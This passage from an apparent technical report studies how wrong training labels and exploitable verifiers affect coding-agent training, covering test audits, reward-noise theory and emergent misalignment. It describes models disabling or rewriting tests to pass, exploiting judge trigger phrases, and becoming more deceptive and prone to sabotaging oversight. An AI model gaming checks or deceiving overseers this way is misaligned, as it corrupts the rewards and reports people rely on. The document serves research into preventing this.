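Let $p$ be the share of proposed fixes that are correct. A fix is correct and accepted with probability $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p$, and wrong but accepted with probability $\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$. The purity of the labels, meaning the share of accepted fixes that are correct, is therefore

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}.$$

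Suppose a model proposes 1,000 fixes, of which 200 are correct, and the check has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10. It accepts 190 correct fixes and 80 wrong ones, so about 30% of the examples labeled "correct" are wrong, even though the check classified 91% of the fixes correctly. This happens because wrong fixes outnumber correct ones by four to one, so accepting just 10% of them adds many wrong examples.

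| Share of proposed fixes that are correct | Purity of the accepted fixes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 9% |

Accepting more of the correct fixes barely improves purity. At $p = 0.2$, a perfect TPR raises purity only from 70% to 71%, whereas halving the FPR to 0.05 instead raises it to 83%. Reaching 95% would require an FPR of 0.0125. If the only check is the model's own report and the model always reports success, both rates are 1 and purity equals $p$.

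### Retrying until something passes

On a task that the model cannot solve, every accepted fix is wrong. If it makes ten independent attempts and the FPR is 0.10, the chance that the check accepts at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Independent retries don't change purity on any one task. With $p = 0.2$, the first accepted fix has a 70% chance of being correct whether it came on the first attempt or the tenth. But retries do change which tasks end up in the data. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks and keeps the first accepted fix for each. On half of the tasks, each attempt has a 60% chance of being correct, and the model can't solve the other half.

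| | Correct fixes kept | Wrong fixes kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 28.5 | 7.0 | 20% |
| Up to ten attempts per task | 46.7 | 35.8 | 43% |

With ten attempts, the data set more than doubles, but 33 of the 36 wrong fixes come from tasks the model cannot solve.

Real attempts resemble each other, which lowers the 65%. If the model writes the same wrong patch every time, the tests give the same result every time, and ten attempts are no more likely to produce a false label than one. In a less extreme case, the tests for a fifth of the impossible tasks might accept half of all wrong attempts, while the tests for the rest accept none. The average FPR is still 0.10, but only about 20% of the tasks would yield an accepted wrong fix. A developer who keeps every accepted run should still expect one accepted wrong run per ten attempts in all these cases, but correlation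 concentrates these runs in fewer tasks and makes them repeat the same mistakes.

A cap on runs per task limits how often one loose test can put the same wrong fix into the data. Pan and colleagues chose a cap of two in one of their experiments, and Yang and colleagues allowed three for SWE-smith. Their reason, though, was that too many examples of easy tasks hurt training. In a repair loop, a model that reads each error message can adapt to the check, so its later attempts may be more likely than its first to pass it with a wrong fix.

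Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models attempt short programming exercises repeatedly, accepted programs that passed the benchmark's original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on them. False positives became more common as the number of attempts grew, because models solved the easy exercises within a few tries and only the hard ones remained. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for Code Llama, a difference they could not explain. Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. They suspected that the same errors would spoil training sets built by rejection sampling, but did not train any models to test this.

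### The SWE-Gym audit

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. In November 2026 they published an audit of SWE-Gym in which they looked for both false negatives and false positives and required a demonstration of each error.

To find false negatives, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests and judged whether it might reject a correct patch. If either judged that it might, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the human fix in the suspect detail. The assertion counted as an error only if the tests rejected this alternative when the agents ran them. Models still had to judge whether the alternative was a reasonable reading of the issue, so two researchers checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 flagged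 assertions.

Researchers judged the assertions in 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. In one task, the issue specifies that a library should raise a particular error, but the hidden test also requires an exact message that the issue doesn't include. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added one sentence giving the message, it succeeded in seven of eight.

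These errors are most common in the tasks that look hardest. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those that the base model never solved in eight attempts had such a flaw, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. (Including flaws that the researchers could repair by rewording the task raises these figures to 83% and 28%.) Human annotators' labels from an earlier study show a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. A developer who takes a zero pass rate as a sign of difficulty will therefore usually be looking at a faulty test.

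Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct passing patches from the base model on tasks that had survived the first part of the audit. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models called it wrong and a script showed that it broke something the human fix did not. By this rule, 26.1% were wrong and 37.3% were undetermined. The two models agreed that a patch was correct in just over a third of cases. The rule misses incomplete fixes that break nothing else, so 26.1% looks like an underestimate. However, when the two human checkers reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed on only 10 and the other on only 12.

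The 26.1% is a share of the accepted patches, not of the wrong ones, so it implies a purity of at most 74% but is not an FPR. The base model's pass rate on these tasks was about 50%, which allows a rough estimate of the FPR. Out of 100 attempts, 50 pass and about 13 of those are wrong. If the 50 rejected attempts are all wrong too, the tests accept 13 of 63 wrong patches, or 21%.

The tests on SWE-Gym's hard tasks are apparently harder to fool, which makes that rate lower there. If the rate were the same on every task, wrong patches alone would more than account for the 12.5% pass rate of a task that the model passes once in eight attempts, and nearly all passes on hard tasks would be false. But wrong patches made up between 19% and 36% of the passes at every level of difficulty, so false passes are much less concentrated on hard tasks than the simple retry calculation predicts. The calculation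 fits best where one check, such as a lenient judge, is equally easy to fool on every task.

### Why a pass-rate filter keeps the harmful errors

Developers often drop the tasks that a model never solves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repeated failure as a practical filter, but not as proof that a task is impossible. As the 74% figure suggests, this filter removes many bad labels, but they are the ones that do the least harm.

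When a test rejects every reasonable patch, all eight attempts get zero, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. The false labels that change the model are on tasks where some attempts pass. Zhang and colleagues followed the 142 flawed tasks in their sample through three training runs:

| Flawed tasks | Number | Share of all groups | Share of the groups that train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
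| Never solved beforehand | 57 | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved beforehand | 85 | 16.6% | 19.5% |

Dropping the never-solved tasks removes 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the flawed groups that affect training.

One task that remains after filtering is to add a warning to pandas, a data-analysis library, for users who pass JSON text in an outdated way. The issue doesn't specify the warning's wording, but the hidden test requires the project's own sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the project's sentence and passed, and four failed only because their wording differed. Training then pushed the model towards the project's wording, which it could only have guessed or remembered.

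### What audited tasks did for training

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The first set contained original tasks. The second replaced the never-solved tasks with ones the model sometimes solved. The third contained audited tasks of the same difficulty as the first set, and the fourth contained the same tasks as the third, with extra tests to catch wrong patches.

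| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, pass-rate filter | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks, extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Auditing gained 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Averaged over the two, every run on audited tasks improved more than every run on original tasks, though on each benchmark separately the best original run beat or came close to the worst audited one. This is decent evidence that auditing helps, but only for one model and one training recipe. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a reworded description, so the gain comes mostly from replacing bad tasks rather than repairing them. The evidence on the pass-rate filter is weaker. Its average gain over the base model was 0.9 points, below the 1.4 for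 unfiltered tasks, but it would have been 2.3 without one very poor run.

The 493 extra tests, which covered 143 of the 512 tasks, made no detectable difference, though they caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that passed during training. The average reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points. Nearly all of that drop came from stricter grading, since the new model passed the extra tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the earlier one in the two runs where the researchers could compare them.

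Even so, wrong patches may be harmful as labels. Three quarters of them still earned full reward. The benchmarks also grade with their own imperfect tests, so a model that had learned to write fewer deceptive patches might not score any higher. The extra tests were much better at catching old mistakes than new ones. They rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches found before training (55%), but the tests had been based on those patches. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues more generally that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that verifiers have to develop along with it.

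Liu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Arctic-SWE. They took 17,861 tasks with working fail-to-pass tests from three public collections. A model wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned full reward. They strengthened the tests for 92% of these and trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. After 200 training steps, the copy trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The copy trained with the old tests had reached no more than 55.5% by step 350, although it appeared to have mastered more of its training tasks (40.9% against 29.0% at step 250).

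The two findings are compatible because every task in the Arctic-SWE comparison had tests known to be too loose, whereas the audit strengthened only 28% of its tasks. But most of the Arctic-SWE comparisons rest on a single run per condition, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Even a label that was correct when it was stored can go out of date. The Arctic-SWE software retires a task once all eight attempts succeed, and one of its progress measures then counts that task as solved for the rest of training. Between steps 250 and 450, this measure fell by only 3.4%, while the small model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 13.4%. When the researchers retested a sample of retired tasks, the average reward had dropped from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500, so the model was forgetting how to do tasks that were still counted as solved. A larger model, with 9 billion parameters, showed hardly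 any such decline.

### Supervised training without verification

All these training comparisons used reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, keeping unverified runs has sometimes done no measurable harm, and SERA is the strongest example. After saving the teacher's first patch, Shen and colleagues had the teacher write a description of the change and then try to reproduce it from the description alone. They scored the second patch $P_2$ by how many lines of the first patch $P_1$ it contained:

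$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}.$$

With up to 7,400 examples, models trained on runs with different values of $r$, from complete agreement to none, all scored within 2.9 points of each other. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.066$), so a small effect remains possible.

This is weaker evidence against verification than it appears, because the experiment compares degrees of agreement with the teacher's patch, not correct fixes with wrong ones. A run with $r = 1$ reproduced that patch, which nobody tested, and a run with $r = 0$ may be a good alternative. A comparison with SWE-smith is more informative. With the same teacher, base model and number of examples, training on SERA's data gave 30.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and training on SWE-smith's test-verified data gave 25.3%. But SWE-smith's data had worked better with an older base model, so testing is only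 one of several differences between the datasets that could explain the gap.

Shen and colleagues suggest that models learn useful skills even from incorrect runs, such as finding the right file and turning an intention into an edit. In a cleaner test, using mathematics, *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on 19,000 solutions with correct final answers and another on 19,000 solutions to the same problems with wrong final answers. Both did better on the 2024 AIME competition than a standard version without this training, which scored 10.0%. The copy trained on correct solutions scored 52.8%, and the copy trained on wrong ones scored 41.7%.

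Fine-tuning trains a model to copy everything in a run, and much of a strong teacher's failed run is competent work. GRPO learns only from the difference between accepted and rejected attempts, so when a label is false, it has nothing else to learn from. This would explain why verification seems to matter less for SERA than for the SWE-Gym audit. It also suggests that the tolerance for unverified data has a limit, and Shen and colleagues themselves expect that verification may become necessary once a model has learned the basic skills.

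A model has less to learn from its own successful runs than from a stronger model's. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of their own model's runs, all of which had passed the tests, to the 491 from stronger models, the score on a smaller version of SWE-bench fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. A weaker model has a lower $p$, so its passing runs probably have a lower purity. But these runs may also have favoured easy tasks, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

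Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, looked at passing runs that did not deserve to pass. They removed about 500 low-quality runs from 14,600, including some in which the agent had altered the tests, and the trained model's score rose from 40.4% to 41.0%. It rose a further 1.2 points when they added 4,000 runs that had found the right file but failed to fix the bug. Both gains could easily be chance, because repeating the same training in Shen and colleagues' experiments typically moved a score by about 1.2 points.

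### Keeping failures as failures

Tao and colleagues knew those 4,000 runs had failed when they included them, which is different from storing them as correct fixes. Failure labels even score higher on the purity formula. In the worked example, the check rejects 730 of the 1,000 fixes, and 720 of those are wrong, so 98.6% of the failure labels are right, compared with 70% of the success labels.

One use for labelled failures is to train a verifier. Pan and colleagues trained a model to distinguish 1,318 successful runs from 1,318 failed ones. Choosing the best of 16 attempts with this verifier raised their agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0%. Without such training, a model may be useless as a verifier. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), the untrained model classified almost every run as correct. Fine-tuning on labelled runs raised its accuracy to 66% and reinforcement learning raised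 it to 78%, but it still accepted 36% of the failed runs. At $p = 0.2$, a check with that FPR would give a purity of at most 41%, so this verifier should not label training data by itself.

Agents can also be trained directly on their failures. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as putting a marker in front of a failed run or having a stronger model rewrite it into a correct one. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during a critical phase of training, one more wrong answer labelled as wrong could improve accuracy ten times as much as one more correct answer. Plausible near misses helped most. A wrong patch that passes the tests is this kind of near miss, so labelling it "correct" adds a particularly bad example to the training data and loses a particularly good negative one.

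Failure labels need checking too, since the 98.6% figure depends on an assumed TPR of 0.95, and more than half of the SWE-Gym tasks judged in the audit had a test that rejects correct fixes. On the never-solved tasks, a training set of "failures" could contain many patches that fixed the issue as described. It is safer to record that a patch failed a particular named test than to label it "wrong". If somebody later finds that the test required an unstated error message, the developer can find every run that failed it and grade those runs again.

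## What wrong labels do to the trained model

How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether they merely slow learning or send it in the wrong direction. Replacing the faulty tasks in SWE-Gym raised a model's scores by only two to three points, but in other experiments, wrong rewards have destroyed nearly all of a model's skill.

### Random errors and the sign of J

In the simplest case, a verifier errs at random, with the same error rates for every answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the direction of learning under GRPO then depends on one number, known as Youden's index:

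$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

This is the difference between the average reward for a correct answer and the average reward for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 80%.

| Verifier | Average reward, right answer | Average reward, wrong answer | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2 ($J = 0.7$) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
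| TPR 0.5, FPR 0.5 ($J = 0$) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR 0.5, FPR 0.6 ($J = -0.1$) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

GRPO makes above-average attempts more likely. With the first verifier that favours the right answer, and with the third it favours the wrong one. With the second, neither answer gains on average. If $p$ is the probability of the wrong answer, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

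where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. Learning is fastest when the model is right about half the time.

As long as $J$ is positive, a noisy verifier should eventually bring the model to the same accuracy as a perfect one. At $p = 0.5$, the model learns half as fast with a verifier that rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts 25% of wrong ones ($J = 0.5$). This slowdown grows later in training. Without false negatives, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, so halving it takes about 1.4 times as much training. With any false negatives, the share falls in proportion to $1/t$, so halving it takes twice as much.

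Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping test verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 training steps per run. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | FPR | TPR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
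| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

A verifier only slightly worse than chance wiped out almost everything the model could do. The two rows with $J = 0.3$ also suggest that false negatives cost less than false positives. The formula agrees for a model that still gets most answers wrong, because accepted answers are then rare and each gets a large advantage. (Rad and colleagues instead cite the late-training result, which points the other way.)

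The experiment supports the threshold at zero much better than the claim about final accuracy. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught up. The theory's prediction for final accuracy also changes if developers add a KL penalty, which this experiment left out. With it, training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller $J$ means lower final accuracy however long training continues.

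### Learning at J = 0

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. With probability $q$, they inverted every test result for all 16 attempts in a group, so $J = 1 - 2q$. At 20% noise, the model's average score over two late evaluations was within one point of the 89.0% it scored without noise. At 30% it was two points lower. The 95% confidence interval for the difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the result is less certain than the title implies.

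Inverting a whole group is fairly mild noise. It reverses every advantage exactly, so on average the model still gets $1 - 2q$ of the normal training signal in the right direction. At 10% noise, inverting whole groups lowered the best score by about one point, while inverting single attempts or single tests lowered it by about four. $J$ was the same in all three cases, but the results for single attempts and single tests come from only two runs each.

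At 50% noise $J$ is zero, and the theory predicts no learning. Yet each run's best score averaged 59.9%, up from 48.7% before training. This doesn't refute the theory, because one part of the reward had no noise. An attempt without a properly marked block of code received −0.25, and Plesner and colleagues never inverted that penalty. Early in training, many attempts reached the length limit before finishing, so a model could improve considerably just by learning to produce the code block. Using each run's best evaluation also inflates the average.

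Plesner and colleagues then tried 25 combinations of FPR and FNR (the false-negative rate, $1 - \mathrm{TPR}$), each from 5% to 50%. The best scores ranged from 90.6% down to 78.1%, with the lowest where both rates were 50%. Even that score is far above 59.9%, although $J$ is zero in both cases. In this grid, the software decided separately for each group whether to apply false positives and whether to apply false negatives. When it applied only one kind, every attempt with code got the same reward, apart from the formatting penalty. At 50% and 50% this happens in half of all groups, which would give the model a much less noisy training signal for formatting.

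The grid can't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. Because of how it applies the errors, swapping the two error rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from formatting effects. All cells used one random seed, and cells with swapped rates still differ by up to 2.6 points, so smaller differences in the grid mean little.

### Errors that a model can learn

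A verifier that errs at random favors different wrong answers each time, so over many groups it doesn't reinforce any particular one. A verifier that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer reinforces it every time, and the model can learn to produce it.

Suppose a model answers 100 arithmetic problems. It works 95 of them by hand and gets 20 right. In the other five it writes Python code, which it can't run, and makes up the output, so its answers are wrong. The verifier is perfect except that it accepts anything containing the word "python". Its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 5 out of 80, or 6%, so $J$ is 0.94. But writing Python earns an average reward of 1, and working by hand earns 0.21. Training will favour Python, and the FPR will rise as the model uses it more often.

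Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment and several like it in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums of decimal numbers, so they could calculate the true accuracy throughout. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect verifier and 0.6% with the "python" error.

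| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Mostly slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects all answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

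"Certainly" did less damage because the model added the word before an ordinary solution. Once nearly every answer contained it, right and wrong answers earned the same reward, so the reward could no longer improve the model. TPR and FPR had both reached 1, and $J$ had therefore fallen to zero during training.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given to all the answers that contained a trigger. The average is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. Common triggers led to collapse if their average was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative average usually faded before they did any harm.

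A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. When the verifier accepted near misses both above and below the right number, accuracy stalled. Egashira and colleagues then had it accept near misses on one side only, which cut the initial false positive rate. The models did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

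False negatives did less harm because the model could find another way to earn the reward. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that caused errors in the language detector. But if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the model has no rewarded answers to learn from in that subject.

Using a perfect verifier for one training step in ten mostly kept runs from stalling, but preventing collapse required using it for half the steps. The models still usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

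### Agreement across 58 studies

Other studies show the same division. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, and that false positives cause stalls or collapse when a model can learn to trigger them. Real judges do give false positives that a model can learn to trigger. In one study, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as an answer. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

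Systematic errors do less harm when the model can't trigger them at will. Loose tests on short Python problems raised the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. When researchers used a model's own typical mistakes as the reference answers, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points when every label was wrong. Gupta and Joshi reconcile Plesner and colleagues' results with a paper that calls noisy data "destructive" by pointing out that Plesner and colleagues studied random inversions, while the other paper studied wrong labels that resemble the model's own errors.

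$J$ doesn't fully explain how reward errors affect training, even when the errors are random. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark after training with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with inverted rewards on only 30% of the questions, although $J$ is 0.4 at that noise level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

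Qwen's apparent tolerance of wrong labels also calls for caution, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possible reason is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each.

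### Correcting the gradient

If a team knows how often its verifier errs, it can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues proposed two methods based on their noisy-channel model. The backward correction replaces each observed reward $\tilde{R}$ with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But the correction divides by $J$ (TPR − FPR), which magnifies random variation in the rewards when $J$ is small. GRPO's normalisation would also undo the correction completely, because it removes any constant shift or scaling, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected rewards directly instead of the normalised advantages.

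The forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It weights accepted answers by the FNR and rejected answers by the FNR minus 1, or 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. Correct answers then get an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so the model learns by moving away from wrong answers.

A small language model can estimate the false negative rate (FNR) during training by rechecking some of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based verifier accepts 300 of 1,000 answers. The language model rechecks 70 of the 700 rejected answers and finds that five were correct. That suggests about 50 false negatives among the 700, and an FNR of 50 out of 350, or 14%, provided the 300 accepted answers were all correct.

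Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the errors were artificial false negatives that depended on format. With real verifiers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. A related method gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with reward models. But the forward correction failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

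Neither method has been tested against false positives that the model can learn to trigger, and there is little reason to expect either to work. Both give every accepted answer the same value, so a wrong answer accepted because it contains "python" would still count as much as a correct one. Removing the weakness from the judge is more promising. In one study, fine-tuning a judge on phrases known to fool it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. However, a new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

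### A habit of cheating from 1.2% of the data

A model can also learn to cheat from a few examples before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test. The model could solve the puzzle or rewrite either file so that the test passed. A separate check, hidden from training, recorded whether the answer was right.

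The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, the same kind of filter used to produce most coding data. About 1.2% of these involved cheating, so 98.8% of the labels were correct, a far higher share than in the SWE-Gym audit.

Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained by reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the other six on the filtered attempts and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and their true accuracy collapsed. The remaining four cheated much less or hardly at all. Qwen2.5-7B also seems to have learned its method of cheating from the filtered attempts. It almost always disabled the test, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the target number.

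Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 attempts, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. They kept the size fixed to separate the effect of the share of cheats from that of the amount of data. Larger shares generally led to earlier cheating. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time with any of the three shares, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the smallest share and around 50% with the other two. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

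The share of clean examples in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to its safety. Random mistakes in 1.2% of the examples would probably have had little effect, but the faulty examples here all demonstrated the same behaviour, which the later reward also accepted.

### Misbehaviour outside the task

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on 6,000 examples of wrong advice on a single subject. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

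A faulty reward can have this effect even when the model has no bad examples to copy. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, in effect a verifier with a negative $J$. The model became less accurate and more willing to give harmful or unethical answers. Another model, which they trained to cheat on real coding tasks, scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived users more, made more false statements and was more likely to sabotage oversight.

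How much bad data it takes to misalign a model depends on the kind of data. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were wrong for health advice, and 75% for insecure code. When 5% were wrong, Wang and colleagues already saw more activity in an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona", although the model's answers still looked normal.

More recent models show the effect too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers over 95% of the time before training on wrong advice, and misaligned ones over 40% of the time afterwards. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that rewriting the same content in another format, such as code instead of advice, could greatly reduce the effect. All these datasets contain deliberately bad answers, whereas most errors in unverified repairs are honest mistakes, so none of the percentages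 apply directly to repair data.

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the damage with 120 examples of secure code. After fine-tuning on them, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. But such a model may still be misaligned under other prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also told the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Later training on 10,000 good examples left a similar weakness.

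Developers usually mix bad runs with much more good data, so this hidden form may be more likely. In a coding agent, it would appear on prompts that resemble the agent's everyday work.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model is less likely to adopt the behaviour when nobody asks for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested four such instructions by fine-tuning Qwen 2 7B entirely on programs that gamed their tests. With two of the instructions, the model still solved more problems correctly after training than before. When half the examples were correct solutions, all four instructions worked.

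The suppressed behaviour can come back. A different paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that a model inoculated against insecure code could still become misaligned when told "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that this happened less when the model had generated its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning, but neither eliminated it. Filtering the data beforehand also has limits. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

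## Tracing and testing the paths into a metric

An audit can start from a reward, score or label, work back to everything that can change it, and test those connections. Screening training examples one at a time, by contrast, can miss harmful patterns and does not address the scripts that produced the labels.

### Auditing a small pipeline

Suppose a team trains a coding agent to fix bugs. After each run the harness saves a record, and three scripts use it. The reward script gives 1 if the tests pass, plus up to 0.2 for the share of a checklist the agent has ticked. The score script divides the passes by the number of runs with the status "finished". The label script asks a judge whether the bug is fixed and, if the answer is yes, saves the patch as a training example. The team believes the judge sees only the agent's final message.

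The team first lists every field that these scripts read, including those that come through another program, such as the judge. For each field, it notes who writes it, whether the agent can influence it, and what has checked it apart from the agent's own account.

| Field | Used for | Written by | Can the agent influence it? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Reward, score | Test runner in a fresh container | Only through its patch | The test run |
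| Items ticked | Reward | Agent | Yes | None |
| Run status | Denominator | Harness | Yes, by crashing its container | None |
| Final message | Label, through the judge | Agent | Yes | None |
| Judge's verdict | Label | Judge | Yes, through the message | None |

The team then draws the paths from the agent to each number, with a question mark on every step that nothing has verified.

```
agent ---> patch ---> test run ---> reward, score
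agent -?-> items ticked -?-> reward
agent -?-> run status -?-> denominator
agent -?-> final message -?-> judge's verdict -?-> label
```

Only the first path passes through an independent check. The graph doesn't show how good that check is, so the team still has to find out whether the tests accept wrong patches.

### Influence diagrams and taint tracking

A causal influence diagram is a formal version of this graph. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to work out when an agent could gain by interfering with its own reward. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

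An agent has an incentive to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. It can therefore have an incentive to change the checklist only if the checklist lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward:

$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \text{items ticked} \rightarrow \text{reward}.$$

If the team removes the checklist from the reward, the second arrow disappears. The agent then gains no reward from false ticks, however capable it is, unless some other path connects the checklist to the reward.

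An arrow in the diagram doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive to cheat. If the reward script read the checklist but multiplied it by zero, the diagram could still contain the arrow, although the agent would have no reason to cheat. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule incentives out.

Some paths to the reward are harmless. For example, an agent might add print statements to the program it is repairing and read the resulting log before its next edit. The log affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions. A false log would mislead the agent, so the agent's only reason to change the log is to make it more informative.

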